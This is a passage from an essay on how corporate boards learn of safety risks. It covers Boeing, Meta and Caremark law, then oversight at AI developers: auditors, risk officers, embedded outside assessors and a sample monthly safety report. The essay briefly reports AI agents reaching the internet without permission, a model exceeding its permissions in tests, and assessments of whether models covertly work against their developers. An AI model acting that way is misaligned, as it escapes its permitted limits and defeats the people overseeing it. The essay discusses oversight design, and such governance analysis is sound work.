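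Most plaintiffs fail because the board had some reporting system. Strine mentions a shareholder suit against General Motors after customers had died. The company had a way of reporting risks to its board, and the shareholders argued only that it should have been better. The courts don't ask how well a system worked, or expect directors to know every detail of a large business. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) describes a recent case about a failed investment and explains that directors don't have to detect wrongdoing by outsiders either.

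The law is weakest where executives hide information from the board. In another case that Strine lists, the court dismissed the claim even though managers had deliberately kept information from the audit committee. That is fair to directors, who can't consciously ignore what they never saw. But it means the *Caremark* duty mainly deals with boards that have no reporting system and does much less about a chief executive who withholds information from a board that has one. Executives do have their own duty to pass warnings up.

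### New committees and four missing bolts

Boeing changed its safety reporting before the court ruled. In 2019, after the second crash, the board created an Aerospace Safety Committee, and Boeing set up a safety organisation that reported to the committee and the chief engineer. In March 2022 the court approved a settlement of the shareholders' suit, under which the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for employees who check its aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

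| | Before the first crash | Between the crashes | By January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee for aircraft safety | None | None | Aerospace Safety Committee |
| Regular safety reports to directors | None | None | Many, to the committee and the board |
| Special route for staff concerns | None that led to the board | None that led to the board | Ombudsperson, for staff who do the FAA's work |
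| What directors mostly heard | Production, cost and competition | Management's defence of the plane | Supplier problems, inexperienced workers, quality control and production |

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet, injuring several people. Investigators found that the bolts holding it were missing. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) recount in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that workers had removed the bolts to fix an earlier defect and had not put them back or recorded the removal.

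Shareholders sued again, and Zurn, by then a justice of the state's Supreme Court, returned to the lower court to decide the case. She dismissed it on 13 August 2026. Ninety-five pages of the complaint described reports that the board and its committees had received over three years. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases* (2026), she wrote that the shareholders themselves described "a board that was attentive to safety". Zurn had found too little reporting in 2021, so her finding of ample reporting in this case is good evidence that the reforms changed what reached the directors.

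The reforms had improved the flow of information from executives to the board, but not from the factory floor to executives. Nobody had recorded that the bolts were out, the fact that mattered most on that flight, so executives had nothing to pass on to the directors.

The ombudsperson was supposed to help with that kind of gap for the employees who did the FAA's work. In February 2024, an expert panel appointed by the FAA reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture, and found that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against those employees. The experts had started their review before the door panel came off, so they were not reacting to the accident. Staff who remember what happened to people who used the old channels may not use a new one for years.

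However, the board's members had heard about careless suppliers, new workers and weak quality control, the conditions in which someone forgets to replace a bolt. The plaintiffs argued that the directors kept ambitious production targets anyway. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that the court found the targets broke no law, and that keeping them while knowing about general safety risks was not bad faith. A warning must also be "sufficiently similar" to the later harm, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision*. So the directors acted lawfully, but they may still have chosen the wrong targets. In 2018 commercial pressure may have shaped what Boeing's managers told the board. By 2024 the board was informed, so its decisions are the more obvious place to look for that pressure.

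The 2026 ruling still helps boards that want information. The plaintiffs had treated the reports as a list of warnings that directors ignored. If they had won, cautious lawyers might have told boards to ask for fewer reports. The court refused to turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". The risk now is that extensive reports protect directors in court whether or not they have time to absorb them.

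### Meta heard the concern and could ignore it

Boeing's investors apparently had no safety information to give the board. Investors in Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did raise a safety concern. For several years from 2020, they proposed at annual meetings that the company report on harm to children. The board recommended voting against these proposals, and they all failed.

The shareholder proposals at Meta had little chance of passing because Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, chief executive and chair, controls about 61 percent of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. A proposal he opposes can get at most about 39 percent. The sponsors of the 2024 proposal calculated that it had won most of the votes that insiders did not control. The proposals were also only advisory, so the board could have declined to act even if one had passed.

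Outside investors can't replace Meta's board, but the person who can has a bigger financial stake than anyone else. The board's insulation from outside investors therefore doesn't free the company from pressure to grow. Anthropic's founders hold a similar majority of the votes for the board seats that the trust doesn't fill. If the founders voted together against a safety proposal from public shareholders, it would fail in the same way.

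Meta also seemed to have the relevant facts. Twenty-nine states sued the company in 2023, and the case reached trial in August 2026. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) describes testimony from Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, that internal research showed young users encountered harmful content and behaviour far more often than Meta disclosed. Another internal document showed that only 1.8 percent of teenagers used "Take a Break", a feature the head of Instagram had promoted in public. The testimony doesn't establish what the independent directors saw, but Béjar told the US Senate in 2023 that he had emailed his findings to Zuckerberg, so at least one director had apparently been told of them.

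Meta settled on 26 August, in the second week of the trial, agreeing to pay up to $17.1 billion (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*). Other reports give lower figures because they count only part of the deal. Mint's *Meta shares jump 4% as Facebook parent settles major teen addiction lawsuit* (2026) separates $16.68 billion for the child-safety claims from $459.3 million for older privacy cases. Meta will pay the states over ten years, and the total is less than a tenth of its 2025 revenue. The agreement still needed the judge's approval when the parties announced it.

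Meta has denied wrongdoing. It described the changes as "building on our longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens" and urged its rivals to follow. The changes include a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which parents can lift. Meta's shares rose 4 percent that day, so investors seem to have been glad the trial ended on these terms.

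In an unusual arrangement, the settlement will also give an independent outside auditor broad access to information inside Meta and a way to report directly to the state attorneys general. The Boeing reforms brought more information to the board, but Meta's board couldn't easily overrule the founder, so the states arranged for information to bypass it and reach people who could take the company back to court.

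Shareholders had already sued Meta's directors and officers in a case about privacy rather than children. The $8 billion claim went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first *Caremark* trial of a public company's director, according to a 2026 post by Yehonatan Shiman listed on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page. The defendants settled on the second day, so the court never decided whether they had breached their duty.

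### When hearing a warning creates a duty to act

The Meta proposals came from outside and dealt with a general danger, which probably made them easy to set aside, both legally and in practice. A 2025 case about Regions Bank suggests which warnings a board can legally set aside. EIN Presswire's *When a Whistleblower Complaint Becomes a Board-Level “Red Flag”* explains that the bank allegedly charged illegal overdraft fees and paid $191 million to settle with a federal regulator. Neither legislators' letters about overdraft fees nor regulators' actions against other banks counted as a warning to its board.

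A complaint from a former senior lawyer at the bank did count. In November 2019 the lawyer sent the directors a draft that explained why the fees risked breaking federal law and described internal discussions about delaying changes until the bank found other income. The board hired outside lawyers to investigate. The court held that hiring them was not enough to have the case dismissed, because the directors could have used the investigation to delay acting.

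This gives staff more power than investors in one respect. A shareholder at an annual meeting can tell the board that a product seems dangerous, but an employee can tell it which rule the company is breaking, who knows, and why they haven't fixed it. Directors who read that and do nothing may end up in court. A vague worry is unlikely to create the same obligation to act, which is another reason to let employees send documents to the board.

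### What failures leave out

These two cases suggest that investors' power over a board is not enough to keep it informed about safety. Boeing's investors had that power, but the board still had no safety reports. Meta's investors raised safety concerns but lacked the votes to force action. With those votes, the company might have acted sooner, so the board's insulation from investors may well have done harm by blocking action, though not by blocking information.

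These cases can't show whether insulated boards are generally worse informed than others. People study Boeing and Blue Bell because customers died, and the court files exist because shareholders sued. A director who asks an awkward question in time to stop a bad product usually leaves no public record, whether investors or trustees put her on the board. To compare the two kinds of board, a researcher would need to know what directors heard at many companies, including those where nothing went wrong.

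Comparing Boeing before and after its reforms avoids some of this, since the company is the same, but it still covers only one company. The 2024 accident also came from careless assembly, whereas the earlier crashes came from a design flaw. Nobody knows how many problems the new committee caught.

### AI safety at a listed company

No court has applied the duty to the safety of advanced AI models. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that it should apply to companies whose AI systems improve themselves with little human control, because the safety of such a system is central to everything the company does. The essay acknowledges that *Marchand* involved an immediate physical danger and a heavily regulated product, and that Delaware courts have not automatically extended the case's reasoning to software.

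A suit over a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds shows how hard it is to hold directors liable. The attack reached thousands of customers, including federal agencies, but the courts dismissed the claim against the directors because the shareholders hadn't shown bad faith. The essay concludes that a board's lawyers should present AI safety as a matter of legal compliance rather than ordinary business risk. That would also make it easier for shareholders to sue later, so company lawyers may not welcome the advice.

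Legislation may largely settle which AI risks count as mission critical. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, interprets the cases as treating a risk as mission critical when, for example, breaking a law could stop a company with one main line of business from operating. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to send the state summaries of their risk assessments. A board that ignored breaches of this law would be in a much weaker legal position than one that misjudged a danger no law mentions.

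AI may also change the evidence in oversight cases. Matera (2026), a law professor, thinks the duty itself is unchanged, but that opaque systems make it harder for directors to show good faith while also producing fuller records for a court to examine. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he adds that directors who let an AI system monitor a critical risk need to check periodically that relying on it is still reasonable. This matters for AI developers, which use models to monitor other models.

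Anthropic's shareholders would have trouble winning a case like Blue Bell's. The directors clearly have an oversight system, since they receive Risk Reports and quarterly updates on staff complaints, and have a safety and risk committee. The shareholders would therefore need to show that a specific warning reached the directors, that it resembled the harm that followed, and that the directors knowingly did nothing. If a warning reached only executives, as some at OpenAI apparently did in 2026, it would be poor evidence against directors who had made a real effort to hear such warnings, though it might be better evidence against the executives.

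Delaware has also made it harder to sue directors of listed companies. Amendments from 2025 strengthen the presumption that a director is independent if the board has found that she meets the stock exchange's tests (National Law Review, *Delaware Sees First Court Challenge Under Enhanced Director Safeguards*, 2026). Shareholders can still argue that the directors can't fairly judge a claim because they would probably be liable themselves, but that again requires proving bad faith.

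Only shareholders could bring such a suit, and even if they won, the money would go to the company rather than to the people its model had harmed. The duty gives directors of an AI company a good reason to set up regular safety reports, but it still allows them to approve a launch after reading an alarming report and discussing it properly.

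## Proposals and rules for keeping boards informed

The *Caremark* duty requires directors to try to set up a reporting system but lets them choose its design. Most of the designs that researchers and regulators propose for AI developers enable someone other than the chief executive to inform directors. That person may be an auditor, a risk officer, an employee with a complaint or an outsider working on site. All of these designs also take up directors' time, which is already short.

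### Internal auditors who answer to the board

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) uses "internal audit" to mean a permanent team that evaluates how well the company manages risk and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, rather than to senior managers. People often use the term more broadly, for any check a company makes on itself.

Schuett places this team in the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the staff who provide the product and are mainly responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists, such as a safety team, who support and challenge those staff. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in core operations and so has no work of its own to defend when it reports to directors.

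If a safety team is supposed to monitor every test of an unreleased model, an auditor could compare a list of last month's tests with the monitoring records and tell the board which tests were not monitored. OpenAI's monitoring tools were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Someone with no expertise in AI could have discovered this by making the same comparison, as long as the company kept both lists. Schuett also suggests that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers, which would give staff an independent channel to directors.

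Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with better financial performance, stronger controls and better fraud prevention, and one by Steinbart and colleagues that found audits of IT systems can improve information security. These studies are some evidence that auditors could catch lapses like the one in the example, where they only have to check whether staff followed a rule. They are much weaker evidence that auditors could judge the quality of a safety test. Schuett found no earlier study of internal audit at the leading AI developers.

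Auditors are still employees. Schuett accepts that senior managers can capture them, that audits add friction, and that the benefits depend on auditors being able to recognise bad practice. A board can reduce the risk of capture by hiring, paying and dismissing the head of audit itself. Finding suitable auditors is harder, because people who can find the flaws in a test of an advanced model could probably earn more by building such models.

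Few AI companies have publicly committed to anything like this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and gave seven of them a score of zero for involving internal audit. Some developers belong to large listed companies, such as Microsoft and Alphabet, that have long had internal audit departments. But a department that checks accounts and computer systems meets Schuett's proposal only if the company also has it examine model tests.

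### Risk officers and the 2008 crisis

A chief risk officer is an executive who can object to a decision before it is made, whereas an internal auditor mostly checks decisions afterward. Enough banks have a chief risk officer for researchers to study whether having one helps.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) followed more than 70 large listed US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. Its components included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, whether that officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. They used pay as a proxy for influence, on the reasonable assumption that banks pay more to people they listen to.

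Banks that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Their profits and share returns held up better, and their shares lost less on their worst trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets in the next.

This is some of the best evidence that a strong internal objector is worth having, but it has limits. A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and make safer loans, without one causing the other. The index also combines the officer with the board's committee, and it doesn't measure what the officer told directors. Finally, a bank can estimate its risks from decades of defaults, while a risk officer at an AI company may have to argue against a launch from a few odd test results.

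High pay for a risk officer could even backfire at an AI company, where much of it comes in shares. An officer with tens of millions of dollars in company stock has influence, but also a personal reason to want a launch to go ahead. A board that copies the banks could pay its risk officer well, but in cash rather than shares.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they have a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also helps decide whether a model can go ahead, so directors who ask the officer about a launch may be asking someone who has already approved it.

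### What companies have put in writing

The comparison by Stelling and colleagues covers much more than auditors and risk officers. They divided good risk management into 65 weighted criteria and scored each company's published framework on all of them, producing 780 scores. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues that borrows from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Campos is also one of the scorers, so the scorers had partly set the standard they applied.

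Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median company | Company that copied every best commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance, including boards, risk officers and audit | 20% | 75% |
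| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Governance has the widest gap. One explanation from Stelling and colleagues is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while parts of risk analysis for advanced AI have yet to be invented. Companies can appoint an auditor, for example, without waiting for new research.

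Vaguely worded policies are a problem for directors as well as for the public. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final decision. A director who hears that a model failed a test can't tell whether executives have broken the company's policy by carrying on.

The scores rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. OpenAI's framework, for example, did not mention that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, so anyone scoring only that text would miss the most important power an OpenAI committee has.

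Anthropic's score is now out of date. The trustees' new powers should raise its rating for governance, but the company has also dropped its unilateral promise to hold back unsafe models. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry, so a new comparison might give Anthropic a lower rating for the commitments its overseers have to enforce.

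### What Europe and California require

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and companies can show that they comply by signing its Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The Code uses the European term "management body" for the people who run a company and also for those who supervise them, who on an American board are mostly the outside directors. It asks companies to allocate four responsibilities, and describes an arrangement that it presumes to be good enough:

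| Responsibility | Who holds it under the Code's arrangement |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company handles systemic risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Managing the risk | Executives, with help from operational managers |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
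| Assuring the board that the arrangements work | A head of internal audit or someone similar, with outside assurance where appropriate |

This is close to the Three Lines Model, with a board committee on top. The Code also asks companies to give these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. OpenAI's SSC belongs to the nonprofit's board rather than the developer's, but it may well count as a suitable independent body.

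The Code is more specific about who is responsible than about which facts must reach the board and how soon. A company could set up every role in the table, and its committee could still hear about an incident months later.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to have a process through which certain employees can report anonymously that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

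Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board are therefore partly a legal requirement, and OpenAI has the same duty. OpenAI's reports should go to the directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC), which develops the models. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, should see them too, because he receives whatever the PBC's board regularly receives. So the law partly fills a gap in his rights by requiring that employees' complaints reach the PBC's board even if executives would rather they didn't.

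However, this route protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem while building a product may not qualify. It also depends on how the employee complains. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring did so by email. If they never used the anonymous process, the company could argue that it had nothing to pass on.

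Another weakness of SB 53 is that it sets no deadline for telling directors about a critical safety incident. Developers must report such incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, so a state official could know about one before the board does. Developers that violate their own published frameworks also face fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Such a fine is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the law may have more effect by giving directors a legal reason to ask whether the company is keeping its promises.

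### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators have less to fear from a chief executive than employees do. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. OpenAI announced the first four groups of evaluators on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

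| Group | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI approves in advance which staff it can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
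| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, much longer than the six days outside researchers had on site to investigate the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's post, as quoted by ITPro, assessors may also see source code where their work needs it.

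The assessors' access is still not what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In a statement that thezvi quotes, Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, recalled watching assessors haggle over small improvements in access after Altman had made his pledge.

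OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A company that has just had a serious security failure has good reason to vet the people it lets in, but letting it choose whom the assessors interview is harder to defend. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes this criticism forcefully, and discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

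The most useful term for a board, which critics have paid little attention to, is that Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the SSC. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential material from the public version, but directors will see everything, including results on internal models. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access and can't settle it at the executive level, Transluce can take the dispute directly to the committee. This makes Transluce an independent channel in the full sense, and the clearest example among the four.

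Transluce will also report publicly which access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. A refusal would show directors where to look. They could then use the nonprofit's own right of access to research and employees to ask for the same material.

The arrangement lasts only six weeks and covers only a handful of models. Transluce takes no payment, which helps its independence, but it hopes to return for a longer assessment in early 2027, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

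Apollo's terms show how assessors can end up cut off from staff. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. It also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. OpenAI may have wanted to keep rumours out of a technical report, but few employees will volunteer a concern on those terms, especially after OpenAI dismissed three of their colleagues. According to thezvi, the dismissals were ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration.

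*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Delaying publication is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but it is no reason to make directors wait. The committee could insist on seeing findings the day the assessors finish.

As thezvi points out, none of the four groups will check whether the company follows its own safety rules, which is what a board most needs to know. An internal auditor could check this all year round, and a wider audit by outsiders could also cover it. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched AVERI, an organisation whose framework for auditing AI companies defines four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Directors could ask which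 level an assessor's report would reach before relying on it.

### Writing down who overruled whom

When executives rejected the two employees' warning about monitoring, the only known record was a few emails. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record of every consequential decision, made before anyone acts on it. It would cover:

- who supplied the evidence
- who challenged the decision, and what they said
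- who made it
- whether anyone could still stop or undo it
- what happened afterwards

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record that would name any decision-maker who overrode a warning. The full version would go to a supervisor, and the public would see a summary. Only the full version would name the people who raised objections. They intend the supervisor to be an outside body with authority to stop the company, but a board's safety committee could read the same record.

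The record would need to include decisions made long before a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. At OpenAI, for example, staff advised on 27 June that a test need not stop, and the company resumed testing on 7 July. Both choices mattered more than most releases, but a record of release decisions alone would leave them out.

Rosenbacke and colleagues support the idea with fifty older mechanisms, such as the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line. They found that almost all began as one rule at one point, which one party adopted without waiting for others. This is a good argument for starting small, but weaker evidence that a small start will grow into something effective, because a list of familiar mechanisms leaves out rules that people tried once and forgot.

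A register can also fail in ways that directors would struggle to notice. Staff may record an objection after the decision, so that it looks as though somebody considered it. Or executives may avoid reasonable risks because they fear having their names on a bad outcome. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge decision-makers by whether they disclosed the evidence and answered the warning in writing, and would defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. A company with thousands of engineers would also need a strict definition of "consequential", or the register would soon be too long for any director to read.

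### Letting directors search for themselves

Directors might depend less on executives if they could query the company's data themselves. Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* that AI tools could let them do so. A director could ask which tests had failed since the last meeting, or how this quarter's incidents compared with last quarter's, without waiting for management to prepare a report. In principle, she could see nearly all the information that managers can.

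Larcker and colleagues give no results from boards that have tried this, and they raise several objections. AI tools make mistakes and may answer questions using unsuitable data. They may also produce more warnings than directors can investigate, and the record of an ignored warning could later count against the board. Directors who can examine everything may start managing the company, leaving nobody to oversee the managers.

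Models have improved since Larcker and colleagues wrote in March 2025, but a later example suggests that their worry about errors still applies. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach had so much material to analyse that they relied heavily on AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as Mother Jones reported. Greenblatt is a specialist who knew what to check, but a part-time director reading a polished summary might not know.

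AI developers have a further difficulty, because the obvious tool for their directors would be one of the company's own models. OpenAI's directors, for example, would be using an OpenAI model to check whether OpenAI's models were working as intended. A tool from another company would avoid that problem but would give a rival's product access to OpenAI's secrets. Either tool could find only what somebody had recorded, so it would not have helped at Boeing, where nobody recorded that the bolts had been removed.

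Larcker and colleagues expect executives to use AI as well, rehearsing presentations with a system that points out weaknesses and predicts directors' questions. This could improve their proposals, but it could also help them evade directors' questions.

### Too much to read

A committee that adopted all of these ideas would receive audit reports, briefings from a risk officer, quarterly complaints from staff, findings from several assessors, a register of decisions and a search tool that issued alerts automatically. Shapira and colleagues think boards already receive so much information that adding more would not help.

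According to Shapira and colleagues, regulators since the early 2000s have told boards to oversee financial reporting, money laundering, data security, climate risk and much else. Each demand was reasonable by itself, but boards have barely grown and meet about as often as before. From interviews with directors and research on decision-making, the researchers conclude that overloaded directors fall back on mental shortcuts and lose the motivation to learn about unfamiliar subjects. As a group, directors spend their time on whatever is prominent or legally required, even when something else matters more.

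On this account, directors' scarcest resource is the time they spend thinking about a problem together. Better summaries help each director get through the papers, but they don't lengthen the meeting. Better tools may not even save reading time. Larcker and colleagues note that companies that greatly increased the flow of information to directors found that directors took longer to prepare, because everyone expected more of them.

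Shapira and colleagues want regulators to consider withdrawing many of the rules that require board involvement. Regulators would tell a company how to behave and let the company decide who inside it should make sure that happens. They also want courts to hold directors responsible only for important matters.

That advice works best where a regulator can see the behaviour. An inspector can test ice cream for listeria without knowing what the board discussed. Much of what went wrong at OpenAI in 2026 happened in internal tests that no regulator was watching, and outsiders learned of the early warnings only after the damage. While that remains the case, people inside the company have to report such problems to somebody with power over it, most obviously the board.

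A specialised committee is also less overloaded, because it doesn't have to fit safety between executive pay and the annual budget. But its members are usually still part-time, so overload remains a good reason to be strict about what reaches them. This favours having auditors and risk officers sort through material before directors see it, rather than sending the committee a full register of decisions every month.

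### A one-page monthly report

The report below is for an invented company. It covers June and reaches the safety committee on 1 July.

| Heading | Entries for June | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Releases planned | Model A: public release on 14 August, a date promised to two customers. Model B: internal use from 10 July | Head of product |
| Tests failed | Model A exceeded its permissions in 3 of 40 trials. Retest on 8 July | Head of safety testing |
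| Tests skipped or unmonitored | Two tests ran for nine days without monitoring. Monitoring resumed on 19 June | Internal audit |
| Incidents | An agent reached the internet without permission on 22 June. Cause unknown. Testing continues | Head of security |
| Objections overruled | A member of staff asked to pause testing after the incident. The head of research refused on 23 June, citing the August date | Chief risk officer |
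| Items added directly | An outside assessor has waited five weeks for training records | The assessor |

The heads of internal audit, risk and security, and any outside assessor, may each add an item to the report without the chief executive's consent. Any employee may do the same through a confidential contact who works for the committee. The chief executive receives the report at the same time as the directors and may attach a reply, but may not change or remove an entry. The committee's own secretary compiles the report and, if there are too many items for the page, shortens some and lists the rest by title, so that nobody in management decides what to leave out.

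Every heading needs an entry, even if it is "none". An executive who says nothing about a skipped test can later claim that it didn't seem important, but writing "none" would be a false statement to the board, which is easier to prove and punish. The report includes the name of the person who overruled an objection but not the person who raised it, though the committee can ask for that name in confidence.

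The first row is on the same page as the failures so that directors can see at once that the model that exceeded its permissions has a launch date promised to customers, and that the head of research cited that date as a reason to continue. If one paper covered products and another covered safety, directors might never make the connection.

Monthly reports are too slow for an emergency, so anyone allowed to add an item should also be able to call the committee's chair. But monthly reports would have been quick enough for much of what happened at OpenAI. A report on 1 June could have included the late-May discovery that agents were on the internet without permission, and one on 1 July could have included the alarm of 27 June. Both reports would have come before the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

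That depends on how the company defines an incident. If the rule had required reports of "serious" incidents, OpenAI's staff might have left out what they saw in May. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* describes a similar problem with outsiders. Independent researchers said that OpenAI at first disregarded the security flaws they reported. A better rule would list plain events, such as an agent going somewhere without permission, a monitor being off, or an outsider reporting a way in. Staff would then have to report every such event, and the committee could decide whether it mattered.
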